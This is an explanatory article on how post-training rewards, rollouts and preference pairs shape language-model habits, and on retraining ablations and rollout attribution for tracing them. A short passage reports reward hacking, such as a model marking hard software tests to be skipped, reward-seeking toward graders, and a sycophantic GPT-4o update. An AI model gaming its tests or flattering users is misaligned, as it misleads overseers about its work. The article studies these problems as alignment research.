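# Tracing a trained behavior to its rewards: retraining experiments and rollout attribution

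## How rewards, rollouts and preference pairs shape a model

Developers train a large language model in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. In post-training, which covers everything after that, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent through a series of shorter stages. They do this partly by showing it good responses and partly by scoring the responses it writes itself. The finished model sometimes does things nobody asked for, and its developers then want to know which part of post-training taught it to do them.

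In one harmless and well-documented case, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors, starting with GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. OpenAI eventually connected the habit to a reward meant to encourage "Nerdy", a personality users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. However, the models also mentioned goblins when users hadn't selected Nerdy, and GPT-5.5, which never launched with that personality, mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 had. Understanding how a reward for nerdiness could have this effect requires some knowledge of how post-training works.

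### Stages and reward terms

Most pipelines use the three techniques that *WildTrace* (2026), a benchmark for detecting post-training data, treats as standard. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example responses. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own responses and a scoring system rates them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI that were trained with all three in that order. The team assembled about 2.27 million SFT examples, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 RL prompts for the smaller reasoning model.

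The training stages and their order vary. Developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work with checkable answers, according to the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek has dropped the usual final round of mixed RL. For the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it trained more than ten specialists, each with its own fine-tuning and RL, and then merged them by distillation. In this step, a single student model writes responses and learns to match the specialists' word-by-word probabilities on them. A habit in the student may therefore come from a reward that only one specialist was trained on.

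RL needs a number to maximize, and developers rarely have just one in mind. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered its users, mentions correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written specification and whether users like the answer. Each such score is a reward term. The usual way to combine the terms is a weighted sum:

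$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \cdots + w_K r_K$$

Here $r_k$ is a response's score on term $k$, $w_k$ is the weight the developer gives that term, and $K$ is the number of terms. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a simple real example. DeepSeek trained its experimental model R1-Zero on an accuracy term and a format term, weighted equally. For R1, it added a term for language consistency (the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language) and scores from models trained to judge helpfulness and safety.

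In practice, many terms in the formula apply only to some prompts. In Olmo 3's RL stage, a math answer earns 1 or 0 from a symbolic checker, while an open-ended chat response earns a score between 0 and 1 from another language model acting as judge. The number of prompts of each kind then matters as much as any weight, and anyone who removes a term also has to decide what to do with its prompts. Weights can also misrepresent a term's influence when terms overlap. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) uses covariances to show that when two rewards are positively correlated, each becomes more strongly tied to the total, so two terms that tend to agree can have more influence than either weight suggests.

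### One prompt through GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used RL algorithm for language models that is simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose the prompt is a physics question with a checkable answer, and the developer uses two reward terms, correctness (1 or 0, weight 1) and playfulness (a judge's score from 0 to 1, weight 0.5). The model samples a group of $G$ responses to the prompt. Each response is a rollout, a complete attempt at the task. DeepSeek sampled 16 per question for R1, but this example uses four.

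| Rollout | Correctness | Playfulness | Blended reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Right, plain | 1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | +0.67 |
| 2. Right, with a goblin metaphor | 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | +1.25 |
| 3. Wrong, with a goblin metaphor | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.67 |
| 4. Wrong, plain | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.25 |

The last column comes from subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

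$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

In this group the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.52. The result, $A_i$, is the advantage of rollout $i$, which measures how much better or worse it did than the model's other attempts at the same prompt. The update then makes rollouts 1 and 2 more probable and rollouts 3 and 4 less probable, in proportion to their advantages. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain from shifting those probabilities. Many implementations also add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, though Olmo 3 leaves it out. The updated model then writes the next rollouts. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps with 512 rollouts each, about 5.3 million in total.

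The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO assigns a rollout's advantage equally to every token, the word or word fragment that a model writes at each step. The goblin in rollout 2 therefore gets as much credit as the physics. Over many prompts, the effects of such accidental pairings should mostly cancel out, but the effect of a reward term that consistently gives goblins higher scores will not.

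Now suppose that training has gone well and all four rollouts are correct. With the same playfulness scores as before, the blended rewards are 1.1, 1.4, 1.4 and 1.1. Subtracting the mean removes the correctness reward, which is the same for all four, and leaves differences of 0.15 in either direction. The standard deviation is also 0.15, so the advantages are −1, +1, +1 and −1. They now depend only on playfulness, and its weight hardly matters, since a weight of 0.05 would have given practically the same advantages as 0.5. A reward term with a small weight can therefore have a large effect on training once all the rollouts score the same on the main term.

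Ettinger and colleagues avoid this by not dividing by the standard deviation. In the example, the advantages would then stay at 0.15 and the weight would still matter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out a drawback: questions that the model almost always gets wrong lose influence too, and the rare correct answer to one of them may be worth learning from. For anyone tracing a behavior, this means that the same reward terms and weights can teach different things under two versions of the algorithm.

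Blending also loses information, and *GDPO* (2026) shows how much. Suppose two rollouts are each scored on two pass-or-fail terms of equal weight. Each rollout totals 0, 1 or 2, so there are six possible pairs of totals, ignoring order. After normalization, only two outcomes remain: a tie, or one winner and one loser. A rollout that beats the other on both terms gets the same advantage as one that beats it on only one. An investigator who has kept only the advantages cannot tell which term produced them without the separate scores.

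If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *What Broke & Why* describes this happening to a model before SFT. Its search queries were malformed, every rollout failed the format check in the same way, and the reward stayed flat. RL can only strengthen behavior the model already produces at least occasionally, so a behavior may originate in an earlier training stage, or even in an earlier model. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's SFT data, and describes a loop in which rewarded rollouts from one round of training become examples for another.

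### Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

Some qualities have no checker. For these, developers collect preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, by a person or by another model. One use for the pairs is to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Its training loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

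where $r(x, y_w)$ is its score for the chosen response, $r(x, y_l)$ its score for the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen response's score rises above the other. The trained reward model can then supply one of the terms in the blend.

A reward model learns incidental patterns in its preference pairs along with the intended ones. To limit bias toward length, DeepSeek kept chosen and rejected responses comparable in length across the 66,000 pairs used to train R1's helpfulness reward model. It still used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's second RL stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in ways its developer did not intend. Researchers tracing a behavior learned through a reward model can therefore look for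 its source in both the rollouts that earned high scores and the pairs that taught the reward model to give those scores.

The other use of preference pairs skips the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can train the language model on the pairs directly. The DPO loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

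and training minimizes the average of this loss over the whole dataset of pairs.

- $x$ is the prompt.
- $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner).
- $y_l$ is the rejected response (the loser).
- $h(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities of a response $y$.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to response $y$.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally the model as SFT left it.
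- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function again.

The fraction in $h$ measures how much more probable a response has become since training began. The loss falls when that ratio grows for the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues also showed that a pair counts for more in an update when the current model ranks its two responses the wrong way round. The same pair can therefore change the model a good deal early in training and very little later.

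A model trained on preference pairs learns from the contrast between the two responses in each pair. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. When they fine-tuned a development model on the chosen responses alone, its average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they trained on the pairs, it rose to 72.9. The chosen responses were no longer worth imitating, but the model could still learn from how they differed from the rejected ones. By the same logic, if chosen responses are reliably more flattering than rejected ones, the model also learns to flatter, even if nobody intended it.

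### Checkpoints and seeds

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one point in training. To resume a run faithfully, a researcher also needs the state of the optimizer, which is the running statistics it keeps about past updates. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the earlier OLMo 2, started from a public checkpoint that included this state. Its runs saved checkpoints every 1,000 updates in SFT, every 500 in DPO and every 200 steps in RL.

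A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the data and the responses the model samples. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce models that behave somewhat differently, so a difference between two single runs may come from the seed rather than from what the researcher changed. The OLMo 2 study used the data order from seed 42 and gave its altered model and its control identical post-training settings. The GRPO experiments in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) used three seeds (0, 1234 and 5678).

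### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A developer can find out what a reward scores highly without training anything, by comparing its scores on stored rollouts. OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without creature words such as "goblin", and found that the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets it audited.

Asking what in training caused a behavior means asking how often the model would show it if a certain reward term, rollout or preference pair had been absent. High scores do not answer this, because a reward may favor something the model never produces and so have nothing to reinforce. Training can also produce behavior that no reward term scores. R1-Zero's rewards covered only the final answer and the format, yet its responses grew much longer during training, and at one point its use of the word "wait" jumped.

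OpenAI also found that goblin mentions rose over training by nearly the same relative proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, which fits the idea that the habit spread from one condition to the other. To fix the habit, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data at the same time. It described no run that removed only the reward, so how much of the habit the reward caused is unknown.

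Tracing a behavior to the reward that caused it may not reveal what the model is trying to achieve. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite the example of a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. Knowing which reward caused the running would not have revealed that the agent was indifferent to coins. They similarly distinguish reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped is reward hacking, but it may do so from narrow habit, without reasoning about graders.

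The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and that the agent need not come to value the reward itself. Identifying the reward that caused a behavior therefore doesn't establish what the model aims for. A later forum post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that very different motives can produce the same behavior in training but different behavior in deployment.

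### Retraining and attribution

Two kinds of method address the causal question, and retraining is the more direct. The researcher changes one thing, such as a reward term, a weight or a portion of the data, trains again, and compares how often the original and new models show the target behavior on a fixed set of test prompts. This requires enough compute for at least one more run, as well as the original starting checkpoint, prompts, grading code, reward models and settings. If the judge model has changed since the original run, the new run differs from it in two ways instead of one.

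Attribution uses records from the original training run. For each stored rollout or preference pair, the researcher estimates how far its update moved the model toward or away from the target behavior. This estimate is the item's attribution score. The method needs the training items, their rewards, and checkpoints saved during training, since an item's effect depends on the state of the model that learned from it. Modern RL systems complicate this record-keeping. Olmo 3's system, for example, loads new weights while responses are still being generated, so a single long rollout can come from several versions of the model.

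Few outsiders have the checkpoints, datasets and training code needed to trace a modern reasoning model's behavior to its rewards. The Olmo 3 release is an exception, since it includes them for every stage of training. A company may have these materials for its own models, but attribution scores are still estimates, and the direct way to test them is to remove the high-scoring training items and retrain the model.

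## Two meanings of "without this rollout": replaying old data or collecting new data

When a dataset is fixed, training a model "without" one item means training it on everything else. In online RL, however, each rollout also affects which rollouts the model writes later. Suppose an investigator wants to know how one rewarded goblin metaphor affected a model. The reward made goblin metaphors slightly more common in the next batch, so some of the metaphors in that batch would not exist without it. The investigator has to decide whether to remove those too.

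Replay removes only the rollout's own update and keeps all later training data unchanged. In recollection, the model trained without the rollout generates its own later training data.

An invented example shows how the answers can differ. A model shows some behavior at a rate of 0.10, and one rewarded rollout raises the rate to 0.20. The model then writes a batch of ten more rollouts, and each one that shows the behavior adds another 0.05 to the rate.

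| | Rate after the first rollout | Expected later rollouts with the behavior | Expected final rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.20 | 2 | 0.30 |
| First rollout removed, replay | 0.10 | 2 (kept from the original run) | 0.20 |
| First rollout removed, recollection | 0.10 | 1 | 0.15 |

The rollout's effect is therefore 0.10 under replay and 0.15 under recollection. The extra 0.05 comes from an average of one later rollout that showed the behavior only because the rate had already gone up. The recollection figure measures how much less common the behavior would have been if the model had never learned from the first rollout.

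### Three choices behind an attribution score

Papers on this subject often use similar language for different counterfactuals, as Rege points out in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026). To define what a score estimates, a researcher has to specify the unit removed, what happens to later data, and the quantity measured.

The unit could be a dataset item wherever it appears, a whole rollout, or a single occurrence of an item at one moment in training. Rege uses single occurrences because the same text can affect a model differently at different points. Each occurrence has a weight, normally 1. A weight of 0 means the model generated the data but did not learn from them. In GRPO, deleting a rollout can also change the advantages of the others in its group. In the four-rollout example in the previous section, setting rollout 2's weight to 0 leaves the other three advantages unchanged.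 Deleting it from the group lowers the average the others are compared with, and rollout 1's advantage rises from +0.67 to +1.35.

After a rollout is removed, the later training data can be left unchanged, or the altered model can generate new data, either until training ends or for a limited number of rounds. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) relates recent training records to a nearby checkpoint, while *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* traces effects further into training but keeps the later rollouts fixed.

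The quantity measured could be the final training reward, the behavior of an intermediate checkpoint, or a property of the finished model. An investigator tracing a habit needs to measure how often the finished model shows that habit. A rollout can raise the training reward without affecting that rate.

### What recollection adds to replay

Rege defines an item's influence as the rate at which the measured quantity changes as the item's weight increases from 1. A positive influence means that learning more from the item would have raised the quantity. The central result splits the recollection influence into two parts:

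$$I_{\text{recollection}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_c\big[I_{\text{replay}}(h, c)\big] + \sum_c \dot{Q}(c \mid h)\, F(h, c)$$

- $h$ is the history of training up to and including the item.
- $c$ is a continuation, meaning one possible sequence of all the later data.
- $\mathbb{E}_c$ is an average over continuations, using their probabilities in the original training process.
- $\dot{Q}(c \mid h)$ is the rate at which continuation $c$ becomes more or less probable as the item's weight increases.
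- $F(h, c)$ is the measured quantity in the final model after history $h$ and continuation $c$.

The expected replay influence covers the item's whole effect on the model while the later data stay the same. The sum covers the effect of the shift in the later data. Some continuations become more likely and others less, and the sum weights each continuation's change in probability by the final value it leads to. The sum is zero if the model has no effect on its later data, because no probabilities change. It is also zero if every continuation leads to the same final value, because probabilities add up to 1 and the increases and decreases therefore cancel.

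In the invented example, giving the first rollout a weight of $w$ makes the behavior's rate $0.10 + 0.10w$ when the model writes the next batch. The replay influence is 0.10, whatever that batch contains. If the model generates a new batch instead, each unit of weight also adds an average of one rollout with the behavior to it, which raises the rate by another 0.05, so the total influence is 0.15.

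### A case with opposite signs

In that example, replay underestimates the effect but gets its direction right. Rege proves that even the direction can be wrong, using a two-armed bandit, a standard toy problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms. The learner picks arm 1 with probability $p$, and after each pull it updates $p$ by the rule

$$\mathrm{logit}(p_{\text{new}}) = \mathrm{logit}(p) + \eta\, w R \times \begin{cases} 1/p & \text{if it pulled arm 1} \\ -1/(1-p) & \text{if it pulled arm 0} \end{cases}$$

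where $\mathrm{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $w$ the weight and $R$ the reward, either 0 or 1. Dividing by the probability of the chosen arm makes a reward for an unlikely choice move the learner further.

Rege's main text explains the reversal through a zero reward that steers the learner away from a poor arm. This does not fit the update rule, in which $R$ multiplies the whole update, so a zero reward leaves $p$ unchanged. The proof in the appendix does work, but it uses a different case, in which the first pull earns a reward of 1.

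The learner starts at $p = 1/4$ with $\eta = (\ln 3)/4$. It pulls arm 1, receives a reward of 1 and moves to $p = 1/2$. Arm 1 always gives a reward, and arm 0 gives one almost as often (90% of the time in the figures below). The proof requires a learning rate above 1 in the second round, so the figures use 1.5. In the "without" columns, the first pull has weight 0.

| Second round | Probability, with first update | Probability, without | Final $p$, with first update | Final $p$, without |
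|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1, reward 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.953 | 0.993 |
| Arm 0, reward 1 | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| Arm 0, reward 0 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

With the first update, the expected final $p$ is 0.523. Without it, replay gives 0.528, keeping the original probabilities of the second-round outcomes and changing only the final $p$ that each outcome leads to. By this measure, the rewarded pull of arm 1 slightly lowered the final probability of choosing arm 1. Recollection also changes the outcome probabilities and gives 0.296, so by this second measure the same pull raised the final probability by 0.227. For small changes in weight, the influence is −0.010 under replay and +0.226 under recollection.

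The replay result comes mostly from the top row. A learner still at $p = 1/4$ gets a larger update from a reward on arm 1 and overshoots to 0.993. But that learner would have pulled arm 1 only half as often in the second round, which replay does not account for. The example shows that a reversal is possible, but not how often one happens in real training, because it depends on very large steps, with a single reward moving $p$ from 0.5 to 0.953.

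### What stored data can reveal

Rege proves that even very detailed replay results are not, in general, enough to work out the recollection influence. The proof assumes that an investigator knows the original probability of every possible continuation and, for each one, how the final result would respond to any change in the item's weight.

The counterexample has two rounds. The first item's weight $w$ sets the learner's state to $\theta = w - 1$, so the state is 0 in the original run, where $w = 1$. The second round produces a 1 with probability $\sigma(\gamma\theta)$ and a 0 otherwise, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and that number is the final result. The constant $\gamma$ sets how strongly the learner's state affects the data. At $\theta = 0$, the second round is a fair coin flip for every value of $\gamma$. Replay keeps the recorded outcome of the flip, so changing the weight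 doesn't change the result. Replay therefore gives the same information for every $\gamma$, but the recollection influence is $\gamma/4$, which could be any number.

The situation improves if the model affects later data only through its own actions. In language model training, this means that the choice of prompts and the grading may depend on what the model has written but not directly on its weights. A fixed set of math prompts with a symbolic checker satisfies the condition. A model that grades its own responses does not, because changing its weights also changes the grades. When the condition holds, the probability of a continuation under the altered weight is

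$$Q_{\text{altered}}(c \mid h) = Q_{\text{original}}(c \mid h) \prod_s \frac{\pi'_s(a_s \mid x_s)}{\pi_s(a_s \mid x_s)}$$

Here $a_s$ is the response to prompt $x_s$ in later round $s$, $\pi_s$ gives its probability under the original model, and $\pi'_s$ gives its probability under the altered model after the same history. The probabilities of the prompts and rewards cancel because they are the same in both cases. An investigator can then reweight continuations from the original process instead of generating new ones, a technique called importance weighting. This works only if the original model could have written anything the altered model might write.

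In the invented example, each later rollout multiplies its batch's weight by 0.10/0.20 if it shows the behavior and by 0.90/0.80 if it doesn't. A batch with no instances of the behavior therefore counts 3.2 times as much as before, and a batch with five instances counts 0.06 times as much.

This identity is hard to use in practice. It gives an average over many possible continuations, and a developer normally has only one. The product also has a factor for every later response, and a run like R1-Zero's has millions of responses. Even if each factor is close to 1, the resulting weights can be close to zero or enormous.

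### When the gap is small

If each update is small, one item can change the later data only slightly. For the bandit, Rege proves that the gap between recollection influence and expected replay influence is at most proportional to $\eta^2$, whereas the direct effect of an update shrinks only in proportion to $\eta$. The proof assumes that $p$ always stays between some constant $c$ and $1 - c$, and that the learning rate is at most $c/(1-c)$. This limit is always below 1, which rules out the step of 1.5 in the sign reversal. With a constant learning rate and $n$ rounds left, the bound is

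$$\frac{m\, n^2 \eta^2}{16\, c^3},$$

where $m$ is the steepest rate at which the measured quantity can change with $p$.

The other factors weaken this guarantee for long training runs. Halving the learning rate and training for twice as many rounds leaves the bound unchanged. Rare behaviors also weaken the guarantee. If an action's probability falls to 1%, $c$ is at most 0.01, so $1/c^3$ is at least a million. The true gap may still be small in such cases, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

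Researchers can also compromise between replay and recollection. Rege's truncated version lets the later data respond to the change for $L$ rounds. After that, the data are what the original model would have generated, although the altered model keeps learning from them. Setting $L = 0$ gives replay, and setting $L$ to the number of remaining rounds gives full recollection. The error is exactly the sum of the contributions from the rounds left out. A round contributes a lot only if the altered model still differs from the original, the data are sensitive to that difference, and the final result depends heavily on which data arrive.

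The invented example illustrates this if the model updates after each of the ten later rollouts instead of once per batch, so that increases compound. Removing the first rollout then lowers the expected final rate by 0.100 when $L = 0$, 0.135 when $L = 5$ and 0.163 when $L = 10$.

### Evidence from real training runs

Few experiments have measured the gap directly. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated the influence of training records with and without a term for changes in later data. They tested both versions on two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, by removing random subsets of records, retraining with newly generated rollouts, and comparing the predicted effects with the actual ones. The extra term made almost no difference. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.191 without the term and 0.192 with it for Ant, and 0.218 either way for HalfCheetah.

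The term seemed to matter more in FrozenLake, a small navigation game, where the correlation rose from 0.461 to 0.687. This fits Rege's result about learning rates, since the FrozenLake runs used a learning rate 50 times higher. However, the comparison is noisy. The 0.461 had a standard error of 0.161, and a simpler method that leaves out later training reached 0.538.

The robot results are weak evidence that the gap can be ignored in language models. Training lasted only two rounds, so changes in the data had little time to build up, and neither version predicted the actual effects well. Liu and colleagues say it is an open question when the effect on later data becomes dominant.

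Work on language models suggests that it could be large over a long run. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved every rollout from 1,000 steps of RL on a small Qwen model, then trained fresh copies of the starting model to imitate those rollouts without using the rewards. On a set of logic puzzles, the starting model was 71.9 percentage points behind the RL-trained one. Imitating all 1,000 batches cut the gap to 0.3 points, and imitating only the last batch repeatedly cut it to 0.9.

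So with the last batch held fixed, the other 999 added very little, although the model could not have written that batch without them. Early rollouts may affect the final model mainly through the later data they lead to, and replay omits that effect. This evidence is indirect, because imitation is a different update from RL and the tests measured accuracy, not unwanted habits. And a smaller model needed the last 50 batches to come similarly close on math problems.

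Sheng and colleagues also found that literal replay can fail. When they repeated the original RL updates on the stored rollouts, which should in principle reproduce the original model, accuracy on a math benchmark rose at first and then fell to nearly zero by step 100. Importance weighting, with each ratio capped at 2, delayed the collapse until after about step 600.

They trace the problem to the step that subtracts the average reward. When a model trains on its own fresh rollouts, this subtraction has no effect on the expected update. When the rollouts come from a slightly different model, it pushes the copy further from that model, so small numerical differences can grow. Removing an item makes the two models differ from the start, so a researcher who reran the updates might measure this instability along with the item's effect. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement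 Learning* (2021) reported a related problem in game-playing agents. A network that only watched generally failed to learn adequately from the same data stream that had been enough for an identical network playing the game.

### Which effect a retraining run measures

A full RL retraining run measures the effect of collecting new data, because the new model writes its own rollouts throughout. If a researcher removes a reward term and a habit disappears, the result combines the effect of removing the reward with the effect of no longer training on the later examples of the habit the model would have written.

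However, such a run cannot remove a single rollout, because a new run will almost certainly not produce that exact rollout again. It can only remove things that existed before training began, such as a reward term, a prompt or an SFT example. To measure recollection for a single rollout, a researcher would have to return to a checkpoint saved just before the rollout's update, set the rollout's weight to 0 and continue training. Because Rege's quantity is an average over possible futures, the researcher would need several continuations with different seeds, and several more with the rollout left in.

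A researcher who deletes some stored rollouts and trains on the rest is measuring replay. Even a perfectly accurate replay score can disagree with a full retraining run, because the full run collects new rollouts.

This problem mostly doesn't arise with preference data. When a developer collects all the pairs in advance and trains on them with DPO, changes in the model don't affect which pairs come next. Olmo 3's pairs, for example, came from other models, so removing one would not have changed the others. Rege proves that recollection influence equals expected replay influence in this setting.

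The ambiguity returns if the developer collects new pairs from the current model between rounds of training, or uses the pairs to train a reward model for RL. In the second case, removing a pair changes the reward model's scores, which changes what the language model learns to write.

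## Training again with one reward term removed

Retraining a model without one of its reward terms is a form of ablation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ablation as a controlled experiment that isolates one component and holds the rest fixed. The procedure for a reward term has six steps.

1. Choose the target behavior and fix its test before training. The test consists of the prompts, the number of responses to each, the sampling settings, and the rule or judge that decides whether a response shows the behavior.
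2. Start both arms of the experiment, one with all the terms and one without term $k$, from the same checkpoint and optimizer state.
3. Set the weight of term $k$ to zero in the second arm.
4. Keep all the other settings the same.
5. Repeat both arms with several seeds.
6. Run the test on every finished model and compare the average rates.

The estimated effect of term $k$ is the mean behavior rate with all terms minus the mean rate without term $k$:

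$$\hat{\Delta}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} b_s^{\text{all}} \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} b_s^{-k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of seeds, $b_s^{\text{all}}$ is the behavior's rate in the model trained on all terms with seed $s$, and $b_s^{-k}$ is its rate in the model trained without term $k$.

Suppose a researcher trains three models with a playfulness term in the reward and three without it. Goblin metaphors appear in 11%, 14% and 11% of test responses with the term, and in 3%, 6% and 3% without it. The means are 12% and 4%, so the term added an estimated 8 percentage points. A negative estimate would mean that the term had been suppressing the metaphors. The estimate applies only to this combination of reward terms, since another term that rewards the same thing can hide the effect.

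The two arms have to be compared on a test separate from the training reward. Their reward formulas differ, so their totals aren't comparable, and a model's total can rise while its performance falls. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent, trained on a weighted sum of five terms, that did this. By step 1,000 its training score had risen to about 0.50, but its accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. The test also needs enough questions. For a measured rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 points with 36 questions and about 4 points with 500.

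Step 4 covers more than the training settings. *More* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, also lists the order of the tasks, the code that extracts answers and the rule for choosing which checkpoint to report among the things to hold fixed. For an agent that searches the web, search results can also change between runs. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) repeated a set of searches and found that about 7.7 of the top ten results were the same after a short interval, but only 6.0 after a week. During their main training run, they also ran out of search credits, and one search tool returned only errors for a while. If both arms run at the same time, such disruptions are more likely to affect them equally.

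The removed term may be the only reward on some prompts. Once its weight is zero, every rollout on such a prompt earns the same reward, so the model learns nothing from it. If the researcher deletes these prompts, others take their places in each batch, so the model gets extra training on other tasks. Keeping them wastes some compute but avoids this second difference from the original run.

Step 5 matters because the seed alone can change the result. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), scores varied between seeds by about twice the ±3.4 points expected from the choice of test questions.

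### How GRPO changes the terms that remain

Even if a researcher follows all six steps, the comparison can't fully isolate the removed term's effect under GRPO. GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, and removing a term changes that standard deviation. Suppose a model writes four responses to one prompt. The task reward is 1 for a correct response, and the style reward is 1 for a stylish response and has a weight of 0.5.

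| Rollout | Task | Style | Blended reward | Advantage with both terms | Advantage without style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Right, stylish | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | +1.34 | +1 |
| 2. Right, plain | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.45 | +1 |
| 3. Wrong, stylish | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.45 | −1 |
| 4. Wrong, plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.34 | −1 |

With both reward terms, the correct answers have an average advantage of +0.89 and the wrong ones −0.89, a gap of 1.79. Without the style term, the gap is 2, about 12% larger. Removing the style term therefore also strengthens the training on correctness, which the researcher did not intend.

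This happens because the style scores had been adding to the spread of the blended rewards. Their standard deviation was 0.56, and without style it is 0.50. In general, removing term $k$ multiplies the contribution of every other term to the advantages by

$$\frac{\mathrm{std}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R - w_k r_k)},$$

where $R$ is the blended reward and both standard deviations are taken within the group. The factor differs from prompt to prompt. It can also be below 1 if the removed term tends to conflict with the others, because opposing rewards partly cancel and reduce the total spread. According to *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), such cancellation can bring the standard deviation close to zero, so that dividing by it turns noise into large advantages.

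When all four answers are correct, only the style term gives them different rewards, as playfulness did in the earlier GRPO example. Removing that term leaves the group with no training signal. Some training recipes discard such groups, which can give the remaining prompts more weight.

Removing a term can also make the model learn from a prompt that had no effect in the original run. In an example from *GDPO*, three rollouts score 1, 1 and 0 on one term and 0, 0 and 1 on another. With equal weights, every total is 1, so the advantages are all 0 and the model learns nothing. Without the second term, the advantages are +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41.

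These effects may matter little for final scores. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing at all. All three performed similarly on math problems. Khatri and colleagues conclude that normalization mostly affects how efficiently a model learns and has little effect on its final performance.

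A difference in learning speed can still mislead someone tracing a behavior. R1-Zero's responses, for instance, grew longer throughout training. If removing a term makes a model learn faster, its responses may be longer at step 1,000 because it is further along in learning. Comparing the two arms at equal accuracy as well as at equal step counts can help reveal this.

### Ways to compensate

Replacing the removed term with a constant does not help under GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean cancels any constant added to every rollout's reward. Shuffling the style scores among the rollouts in each group works better, because the scores keep their spread but are no longer related to style. In the example, the gap between right and wrong answers averages 1.86 over all possible shuffles, so it grows by 4% instead of 12%.

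However, shuffled scores also give random advantages to groups in which every answer is correct, and training on random rewards isn't always harmless. Shao and colleagues trained one model entirely on random rewards to check that their gains didn't come from quirks of the Qwen model they started with, and found that training on their real rewards worked better. A run with shuffled scores is therefore most useful as a third arm, alongside the run with the weight set to zero.

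A more exact correction still scores style and includes that score in the standard deviation, but leaves it out of the reward. In the example, the advantages become +0.89, +0.89, −0.89 and −0.89, which restores the original gap of 1.79.

| Treatment of the style term | Gap between right and wrong answers | Signal when all answers are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 1.79 | Favors stylish answers |
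| Weight set to zero, or scores replaced by a constant | 2.00 | None |
| Scores shuffled within the group | 1.86 on average | Random |
| Weight set to zero, original standard deviation kept | 1.79 | None |

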